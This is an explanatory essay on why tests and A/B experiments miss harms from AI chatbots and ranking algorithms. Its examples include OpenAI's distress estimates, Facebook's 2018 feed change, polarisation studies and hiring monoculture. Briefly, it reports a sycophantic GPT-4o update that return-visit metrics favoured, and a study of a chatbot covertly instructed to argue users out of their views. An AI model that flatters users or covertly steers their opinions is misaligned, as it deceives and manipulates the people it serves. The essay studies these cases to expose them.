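On two of the three subjects, the test made the update look considerably better than it was in real use. On suicide and self-harm, the two figures roughly agree, though OpenAI was also adding other safeguards in that period. The estimates from real use are uncertain because OpenAI first has to find the relevant conversations. Still, all six figures show an improvement, which is decent evidence that the hard tests measured a real effect. The tests are much less reliable for predicting how much improvement users will see.

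Experts often disagree about what a good answer is in these conversations, which adds more uncertainty. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 answers, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. A test that uses expert judgment as its standard can't be more precise than that judgment.

### How many users are in distress?

In October 2025, OpenAI also estimated how common such conversations were. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fell into more than one group. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the first two estimates correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

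These figures describe what users wrote, and do not show that ChatGPT harmed them. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who experience mental illness or suicidal thoughts, and some people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. To estimate harm, OpenAI would also need to know how often ChatGPT answered these users badly, how often a bad answer made things worse, and what would have happened if they had talked to someone else or to nobody.

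The estimates may also be wrong about how many people are in distress. OpenAI warns that small changes in method can greatly affect figures for something so rare, and that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. Suppose that 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 400 of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 900 people per million, more than half of them wrongly. The reported figure would be 0.09% when the true one was 0.05%.

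The number of weekly users has since grown by about half, to 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). If the shares of users showing these signs had stayed the same, about 840,000 users a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Those shares may well have changed, because OpenAI expected its estimates to shift as its methods and its users' behaviour changed. The 1.2 billion may also overstate the number of people, because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, according to OpenAI research cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

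OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one. An ordinary A/B test has the same problem because very few of its users will be in a crisis while it runs. Developers who want to know how a model treats these people have to look for such conversations deliberately.

Doing so can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a developer collects 300 typical messages of this kind and the model answers all of them well. By the rule of three, the model fails on at most about 1% of such messages, so these failures make up at most about one in a million of all messages. To get the same assurance about these failures from messages chosen at random, the developer would need about 3 million.

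The saving is possible only if the test prompts are typical. A set of the hardest cases, like OpenAI's, shows whether a new version is better than the old one but not how often it will fail in use. Messages from past conversations are more typical, and developers have begun to replay such conversations through new models before release. But developers can collect only the messages that their detector finds, so people who express distress indirectly are the most likely to be missing from the sample. They may also be the people whose distress the model fails to recognise.

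## What can an experiment on real users miss?

An A/B test avoids some of the problems with test prompts, because real people use the new version for their own purposes. It can still miss a harm that nobody measures, that is too rare to detect with the number of people in the test, that appears after the test ends, or that passes from one user to another. The best evidence on these limits comes from social media, where companies were testing changes to their feeds long before anyone tested chatbots. A feed is the list of posts a user sees on opening the app, ordered by a ranking algorithm.

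### Harms that nobody measures

An A/B test compares two groups only on the outcomes the developer records. These are often outcomes that are easy to log, such as clicks, ratings and return visits. In the April 2025 test of GPT-4o, frequent return visits counted in favour of a sycophantic model.

Twitter had a similar problem with engagement-based ranking, which moves a post up the feed if the algorithm predicts that the user will react to it, for example by replying or lingering. The company's A/B tests showed that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts they follow. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied what time on the site does not measure by collecting the first ten tweets from each kind of feed for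 806 users and asking the users about every tweet.

Tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Users also said these tweets made them feel worse about that side (0.17). They rated the engagement-based feed very slightly higher overall (0.06) but its political tweets lower (0.18). The ranking that did better on time spent therefore showed people political tweets they said they wanted less.

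Asking users what they want doesn't entirely remove the problem. When the researchers simulated a feed of the tweets each person said they valued, it was less angry, partisan and hostile. But it was less partisan mainly because it left out tweets from the other side, and less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the user's own side.

Measuring many more outcomes also produces more false alarms. If a developer checks for 20 independent harms, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. The developer can require stronger evidence for each harm, but the experiment then needs more users.

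### Harms too rare for the sample

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a new version raised that share to 0.165%. Among 800 million users, that would be 120,000 more people a week. The standard formula for the number of users needed in each group of an A/B test is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

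Here *p*₁ is the old rate and *p*₂ the new one. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (its power). The bracketed part reflects random variation between users. With *p*₁ = 0.0015 and *p*₂ = 0.00165, the first term is 7.84, the brackets come to about 0.003145, and the squared difference is 0.0000000225, so the test needs about 1.1 million users in each group.

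Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the rise roughly quadruples the number of users needed.

| Change from a rate of 0.15% | Users needed in each group | Extra people a week among 800 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles, to 0.3% | 16,000 | 1.2 million |
| Rises by a tenth, to 0.165% | 1.1 million | 120,000 |
| Rises by a twentieth, to 0.1575% | 4.3 million | 60,000 |
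| Rises by a hundredth, to 0.1515% | 105 million | 12,000 |

A test with 10,000 users in each group would contain, on average, 15 such people in the old group and 16.5 in the new one. The chance of finding a significant difference would be about 6%, barely more than the 5% chance if there were no real difference, so a developer who reports "no significant increase" from such a test has learned almost nothing about this harm.

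The larger test is feasible for a company of OpenAI's size, but it would expose more than a million people to the worse version, and about 165 more of them would show these signs. It would also leave fewer users for other experiments on the same platform, which often compete for them. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year.

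Frequent updates make rare harms even harder to detect. If ten successive updates each raise the rate of a harm by 1%, the rate ends up slightly more than 10% higher, but a test of any single update would need about 105 million users in each group. A developer could instead keep one group, called a holdout, on the old version through all ten updates and compare it with everyone else at the end. Because the comparison group would be so large, the holdout would need only about half a million people, but they would miss any improvements in the meantime.

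### Harms that appear after the test

Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. At least seven platforms sometimes test a single feature for three months or longer. Otherwise, staff measure a short-term effect and assume it predicts the long-term one.

This assumption usually holds for the outcomes companies care about. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, but found none. The workshop's participants thought published work exaggerates how often such reversals happen, because reversals make interesting stories.

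Most of the exceptions involve the quality of what users see. Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and similar material for one group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months and then rose above that of the comparison group. When Microsoft deliberately worsened Bing's search results, people first put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A short test that counted searches could have made the worse version look more engaging.

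A chatbot that flatters people could follow the same pattern, pleasing them for two weeks but irritating or isolating them after two months. Sigerson and colleagues note that the problem may apply to changes in a language model or a system prompt, but their evidence comes from older kinds of product. That evidence also mostly concerns activity and revenue, and a platform can accurately predict next year's visits without knowing anything about its users' friendships or health.

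Little public evidence exists on long-term effects, even on user activity. Companies tend to stop experiments early when the results are very bad and to reserve long ones for important changes. The changes tested long enough to reveal a delayed harm are therefore not a representative sample of the changes companies make.

### Harms that pass between users

An A/B test assumes that what happens to one user does not depend on which version other users have. On a social network this is often false. Someone with the new version may post more angrily, and friends with the old version will read the posts. This effect, which statisticians call interference, makes the group with the old version a poor guide to what would happen if nobody had the new one.

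Suppose a new ranking rule adds one angry post a day to each feed that uses it. Publishers notice that anger gets attention and write more angry posts. This puts as many as five more a day in everyone's feed, in proportion to the share of users with the new rule. In a test on 1% of users, publishers barely react, and their response adds only 0.05 posts a day to each feed in both groups. The test therefore shows a difference of one post a day between the groups, although full release would give each user six more a day than before the change.

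A larger test would not fix this. If half of all users were on the new rule, publishers' reactions would add 2.5 posts to each group, and the difference between the groups would still be one post. But the group on the old rule would see more angry posts than it did in the small test. A developer who tracked that group as the test grew could notice the increase, although a tense week in the news could also cause one. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) proposes a formal version of this check that combines data from a sequence of experiments and does not require knowing how users affect one another.

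*The Power of A/B Testing under Interference* (Wilson and Uminsky, 2017) proved that interference can also make a test less likely to detect an effect. Researchers have designed experiments that reduce interference, for example by giving the new version to whole communities instead of scattered individuals. These experiments are more complicated and can slow decisions, and they still miss how a publisher who writes for the whole country reacts.

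### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook announced a new way of ranking posts in its main feed, the News Feed. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, explained in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that the company wanted the feed to be more about connecting with people and less about consuming media alone. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, found a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

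The new ranking favoured posts likely to produce "meaningful social interactions", which staff measured in points. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Points from strangers counted for less. The emoji reactions included an angry face, and Facebook had given all of them five times the weight of a like since 2017. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so showed a stronger emotional response.

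The formula did not distinguish warm responses from furious ones. Before any adjustment for strangers, a holiday photo with 100 likes would get 100 points, while a post that provoked ten angry reactions and five long, hostile comments would get 200.

Facebook had tested the change. Metz writes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same documents, that staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. A spokeswoman said the company also ran three tests on a subset of users, with the new scoring at different strengths. Staff built the first version in little more than a month. Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had cut time spent on Facebook by roughly 5%, but chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told users to expect a fall. An internal review later found the new score had been "beneficial for most metrics"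 in 2018, including the number of daily users.

The problems appeared elsewhere, including in surveys that summer, in which many users said that the quality of their feeds had declined. Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

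If these accounts are right, much of the harm came through interference. No publisher or political party would rewrite its posts to suit a small test group, so the tests before launch could not have shown this reaction. But the sources of these accounts had a stake in the matter. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, and politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own negative campaigning. Facebook also pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed.

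Staff could have detected another part of the harm in an ordinary test. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation, reports that a Facebook employee had warned that favouring controversial posts might bring in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material or low-quality news.

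Averages would have made the effect of angry reactions easy to overlook. According to a document from 2020, users clicked the angry face 429 million times a week, but they clicked "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would have added only about 2 billion points to the 63 billion from likes. But they had more influence on the posts where they clustered.

Facebook cut the weight of all emoji reactions to four points in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020, it set the weight of the anger reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and their activity did not change, according to company data scientists. This is good evidence that the old formula had been promoting such posts with little benefit to the company. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the change to the anger reaction,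 because Facebook adjusted several other weights at the same time.

Managers had turned down similar proposals in 2019. In 2020, Zuckerberg was also reluctant to reduce the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares if it meant a material loss of interactions. He had the evidence by then, so this was a failure of judgement more than of testing. Facebook has revised the formula many times since.

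### How much do feeds change people's views?

Showing people angrier posts does not necessarily change what they think. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. These users saw a substantially different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. In a companion experiment, reshared posts amplified political news but had no detectable effect on beliefs.

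These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few months of algorithmic ranking transforms people's politics. Critics dispute what else they show. Milli and colleagues point out that the experiments don't capture how ranking changes what people post. Nearly everyone outside the experiments still had a ranked feed, so publishers and politicians had the same incentives as before, and their posts reached both groups.

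In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested another objection, that switching off an algorithm may not undo its effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the switch in both directions.

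Users who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on a combined measure of policy priorities and views on current events. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Users who switched away from the algorithm did not change significantly. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

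The accounts people followed help explain the difference. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users started following them. People who left the algorithmic feed still followed the same accounts, so they kept seeing many of the same people's posts. Unmeasured differences between people who had originally chosen each feed may also have contributed, and only about 1,200 participants began on the chronological feed.

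Removing a change is normally the best way to show that it caused a problem. But if the change's effects last, removing it may make no visible difference, and a developer would be wrong to conclude that the change didn't cause the problem.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) left X's algorithm in place but changed the prominence of posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension. After three days of ordinary use, the extension altered their feeds for a week, moving these posts down in one experiment and adding more of them in the other.

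An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But the estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals running from almost zero to more than 4 degrees. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the feelings lasted.

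Neither experiment found a significant change in visits, reshares, likes or time on X, and about three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience. A company that ran the same test and looked only at activity would have concluded that the change did nothing, and missed a chance to reduce hostility with no clear downside for itself.

The studies found different effects on feelings towards the other party, but these results may not conflict, because the experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, while the others switched users between whole feeds that differed in many ways. On the evidence so far, a feed can slightly change some opinions within weeks but has less effect on party loyalty. No experiment has measured the full effect of ranking on society, because none has changed the incentives for the people who write the posts.

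### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A more direct worry is that a company could change one line in a system prompt to make its chatbot quietly argue for a policy with millions of people. Earlier experiments showed that chatbots can be very persuasive, but in most of them, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen political topic with a chatbot told to change their minds.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they gave some participants a version secretly instructed to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one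 openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

One reason for the gap is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the participants had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it. This rarity doesn't fully explain the gap, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the covert argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical covert conversation contained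 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. Among participants who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert version's effect was larger, at about 0.1 standard deviations, but still less than a third of the open effect. A determined company could also make a chatbot push harder than this restrained one did, or train a model specifically to persuade.

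Pushing users harder would make detection more likely. Participants who had the covert version were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations. Yet they sent about as many messages as everyone else during the eight weeks. Here too, an A/B test that recorded only usage would have missed these differences in opinion, which showed up in a short survey.

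### Do small nudges add up?

The covert chatbot experiment does not support the common argument that a tiny influence, repeated often enough, will eventually change someone's mind. The chatbot's weekly effects showed no clear upward trend. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but their opinions did not move further. An influence is more likely to build up when it changes what a person encounters later, as X's algorithm did by leading people to follow new accounts.

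Small effects can add up across a population. One percentage point of 100 million users is a million people. But multiplying an uncertain estimate by a large population does not make it more certain. For 100 million users, the confidence interval from Velez and colleagues ranges from 3.7 million people persuaded to 1.6 million pushed the other way.

The effect on a vote also depends on which way the chatbot pushes people. The chatbot in this experiment argued against whatever each person already believed, so its effects on supporters and opponents would partly cancel out. A company that wanted a particular result would have to push everyone the same way. If a ballot proposal has 49.7% support and half of voters use a chatbot that covertly favours it, a one-point rise in support among those users would bring total support to 50.2%, and the proposal would pass. Velez and colleagues also warn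 that an effect of this size could matter in a close election, though they expect smaller effects on issues where people have firmer views.

A small change in the average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a design change raises distress by three standard deviations for 1 user in 1,000 and doesn't affect anyone else. Average distress rises by only 0.003 standard deviations, and a test that compared averages would need about 1.7 million users in each group to detect that rise. If the developer instead counted users in severe distress, and the change raised their share from 0.15% to 0.25%, about 31,000 users in each group would be enough. The second test needs fewer users because the harm is concentrated in severe cases, but the developer must decide to count those cases before the test begins.

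## What changes when many people and firms rely on the same model?

A company can usually measure a harm in an A/B test once it decides to look for it, but no test of a single deployment can show harms that depend on which models other companies use. One cause of such harms is monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. Researchers have studied monoculture mostly in hiring, where employers use software to sort applications.

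### When a better algorithm leads to worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a good algorithm can do harm even in ordinary conditions. People often compare monoculture to farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop, but this harm doesn't require an unexpected event. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm ranks applicants using either its own evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

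Suppose there are three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either is wrong, it is equally likely to rank the excellent applicant second or third.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, which include the excellent applicant 85% of the time (70% + 15%). If both use their own evaluators, the firm that chooses first hires the excellent applicant 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the second firm makes a fresh choice between the excellent applicant and the remaining ordinary one, and picks the excellent applicant 70% of the time. Together, the firms hire the excellent applicant 88% of the time (60% + 40% × 70%).

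| Who uses the algorithm | Firm 1 hires the excellent applicant | Firm 2 does | Either firm does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither firm | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Firm 1 only | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both firms | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

A trial at Firm 1 would produce the results in the middle row, and the algorithm would look like a clear success. Firm 2 would then adopt it too, because 42.5% is better than 40.5%, and both firms would end up worse off than if neither had used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

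The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better on average if its rival used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however good the firms' own evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though doing so makes their combined result worse.

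The theorem proves this effect only for some better algorithms. In the example, it happens only if the algorithm ranks the excellent applicant first between about 67% and 76% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluator. Above it, the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of an independent second opinion.

### Applicants whom everyone rejects

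Monoculture could also harm applicants. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied people who get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with, such as a rejection from every employer. Later studies of hiring call this systemic exclusion. Bommasani and colleagues measure it by dividing the share of people it happens to by the share expected if the decisions were unrelated.

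Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, all ten reject about 1 applicant in 1,000. If they all use the same screening algorithm, all ten reject the same half. An auditor who examined any one employer would find a 50% rejection rate in both cases.

This can happen even when employers use different software. Bommasani and colleagues found that training models on the same data consistently made them more likely to fail the same people. Results were mixed when the researchers adapted one general-purpose model to different tasks, and depended on how they adapted it.

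Buying models from different suppliers may not do much to prevent shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did accurate models from different companies.

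Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would pick the same ones more often than random choice would predict. This may partly explain the link with accuracy, since a good model's remaining mistakes are probably on the trickiest questions. Whatever the reason, shared errors make a second model less useful for catching the first one's mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated 20 firms with the same vacancy, each of which used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had chosen at random and 75% if they had all used the same model. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

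### How training makes models agree

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examined whether training makes such exclusion more common. The researchers tested ten open models from ten providers, each before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. They invented pairs of applicants in 76 occupations and asked each model which of the two to call for an interview. They varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest race, gender and age.

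An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The share of excluded applicants rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the post-trained ones. These were simulated choices between two short profiles, with no real employers or applicants. The models were small enough to run on a single chip, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

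The exclusion rate can rise without decisions getting worse. Ten perfect judges would always choose the better of two applicants, so by this definition they would exclude about half of all applicants. Post-training made the models' choices depend more on qualifications. How well an applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before post-training and 16.5% after. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the rise in exclusion to the models agreeing more often about who was better qualified.

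The differences between demographic groups are harder to justify. After post-training, exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across eight combinations of race, gender and age. Age mattered most: the average rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. The researchers had drawn both groups' qualifications from the same distributions. In eight of the ten models, post-training made the choices less favourable to older applicants.

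Whether post-training made inequality worse depends on the measure. After post-training, the gap in exclusion rates between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between those rates fell from almost three to less than two. The absolute gap is probably the better guide to harm here, because it shows how many more people in one group would be turned away.

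A developer that tested only its own model might have seen that it chose better applicants but was modestly biased against older people, and decided the tradeoff was acceptable. It would not have seen that most of its competitors' models had shifted in the same direction. An older applicant rejected by one employer would then be less likely to find another that judged differently.

### Does a shared algorithm put more people out of work?

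Rejection by an algorithm matters less if employers still have to fill their jobs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) centres its defence of monoculture on this point. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without work whether the employers share one ranking or use 90 different ones. An applicant whom every employer ranks second loses the first job but gets the next. The fear that one bad score shuts someone out everywhere assumes that employers set a fixed pass mark and would rather leave a job empty than go below it. In that case, using different algorithms would get more people hired, but only because employers would fill more jobs.

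Different algorithms can also leave out the same person repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks three applicants in the order Ann, Ben, Cal, and another ranks them Cal, Ben, Ann. Each firm hires its top choice, so Ann and Cal get jobs and Ben does not, even though neither firm ranked him last. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they again hire Ann and Cal. If the firms had shared one ranking, reversing it would have changed who was left out.

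Sharing an algorithm may leave the same number of people without work but change who they are, so a biased one could still shut out a particular group. Many different algorithms seem much less likely to all have the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a group can miss out without being at the bottom of every list. If each available algorithm ranks some group last, sharing one is more dangerous. If none is that biased, a shared algorithm can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture of algorithms still could. They add that discrimination is easier to find and correct when everyone uses the same algorithm.

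Another objection to firms sharing an algorithm is that using different ones would give more people a chance. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this would be fairer when some applicants are better than others. If one applicant deserves a 90% chance of a job and another deserves a 10% chance, giving the job to the first comes closer to what they deserve than tossing a coin.

They also find that a shared algorithm doesn't clearly give applicants more or less control. It may be easier to game and may give a rejected person less opportunity to improve before the next application. But it also reduces the advantage of people who can apply everywhere. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, applicants who sent 30 applications instead of one were about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model. With the shared model,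 those who got jobs also got ones they liked more, because the most popular applicants had more offers to choose from.

### The objections that survive

Hedden and Raghavan partly accept two objections to sharing an algorithm. The first is that several independent judgements contain more information than one. The second is that a shared algorithm may stop learning. If a good applicant makes a poor first impression, the algorithm may stop recommending that person, and nobody will discover the mistake. Separate algorithms give the applicant several chances to be noticed. In the researchers' simulations of 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, firms with separate information hired better people than firms that shared one ordinary algorithm.

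As a remedy, Hedden and Raghavan propose combining the separate algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. In the simulations, firms that shared this combined algorithm hired better people than firms using either alternative. They concede that building it may be impractical, since someone would have to collect every firm's assessment of every applicant.

They also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by hiring good people other firms overlook. Some evidence from language models is consistent with this. When Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with human ratings as the standard, firms did best when they used the latest models from different companies. These models made more similar errors than a random mixture of models, but they were more accurate.

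The reply refutes the claim that monoculture by itself puts more people out of work, but it does not settle who is left without work. If older applicants are near the bottom of every employer's list, they will be the last to find jobs, however many jobs there are. Hedden and Raghavan argue that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, so the same people need not lose out each year, but this would do little to help people marked down for their age, which they cannot change.

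The argument also weakens when the number of opportunities is not fixed. Hedden and Raghavan mention a small caveat even in hiring, where firms that all pursue the same few people may fail to fill some jobs. In medicine, one patient's missed diagnosis does not give another patient a correct one. If a model misses 2% of tumours, a second, independent reader with the same error rate would reduce the misses to 0.04%, but a second hospital using the same model would miss the same tumours. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later work, and they call for studies of real moves towards or away from monoculture.

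### Petrol prices after both stations adopt

The best field evidence for harm that depends on other firms' choices comes from a different kind of software, automatic pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where this software became widely available in 2017. Adoption raised margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays, only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

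Other accounts of the study agree on this pattern but differ on how much margins rose. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report a rise of almost 40% in markets where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), which announces a talk by Ershov, gives 30%. In either case, the percentage rise in the pump price would be much smaller, because the margin is only part of that price.

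The likely mechanism is quick retaliation. Clark and Ershov report that, where all stations had adopted pricing software, a station was more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, earning €100 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and sells 1,500 litres, it earns €120 an hour until its rival responds. The cut is profitable if that takes a day. But if the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, both stations go back to selling 1,000 litres and earn only €80 an hour, so neither has much reason to cut prices.

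A trial at one of the two stations would not have shown this effect, because margins did not rise until the rival also adopted pricing software. The same kind of interference can spoil an A/B test, but here it occurs between firms. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before use. Such tests could reveal the problem if the simulated rivals also used pricing software.

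The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in four habits, such as how often a station changed its price. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these habits changed within four weeks. Stations might have adopted because their margins were already changing, so the researchers used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt. A brand that bought software could have changed its pricing strategy in other ways at the same time, but such changes would not easily explain why margins rose only where every local station had adopted.

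The study is good evidence that wide adoption can cause harm that a single trial would miss. It is weaker evidence about the effects of firms using the same software, because nobody knows whether competing stations did. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which customers do worse as firms' algorithms become more closely correlated, which suggests that similarity adds to the problem.

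In *Pricing Algorithms* (2025), Friberg found that only a handful of Swedish stations used AI to set prices from 2021 to 2023, and that their margins were somewhat lower on average when they did. This doesn't contradict the German result, because so few stations used the software that two rivals would rarely both have had it. But it suggests that a regulator who studied the first few users could have concluded that AI pricing was good for drivers.

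### The words chatbots prefer

The spread of words that chatbots overuse is a much clearer effect of scale, but whether it does any harm is uncertain. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They used word frequencies from before ChatGPT to predict how common each word would be in 2024, and found that words such as "delves" were far more common than predicted. Most of these words concerned style rather than subject matter, unlike the new words that arrived with Covid-19.

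The researchers estimated that people had used language models on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. If a word was expected in 1% of abstracts but appeared in 3%, for example, language models may have put it into about 2% of them. This is a minimum because the models probably also worked on other abstracts without using the word. The estimate assumes that the extra words came from language models and not from authors who had picked them up by reading.

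A test of a single answer would not flag "delves" as a fault. Like ChatGPT's goblins, the habit becomes obvious only when someone counts words across many texts. Critics worry that scientific prose will become more uniform, and that polished writing will no longer be a sign of careful work. But a chatbot can help researchers who aren't native English speakers write clearly, and a fashionable verb in a paper's abstract doesn't make its findings less sound. Word counts can't show whether the benefits of this help outweigh the harms that critics fear.

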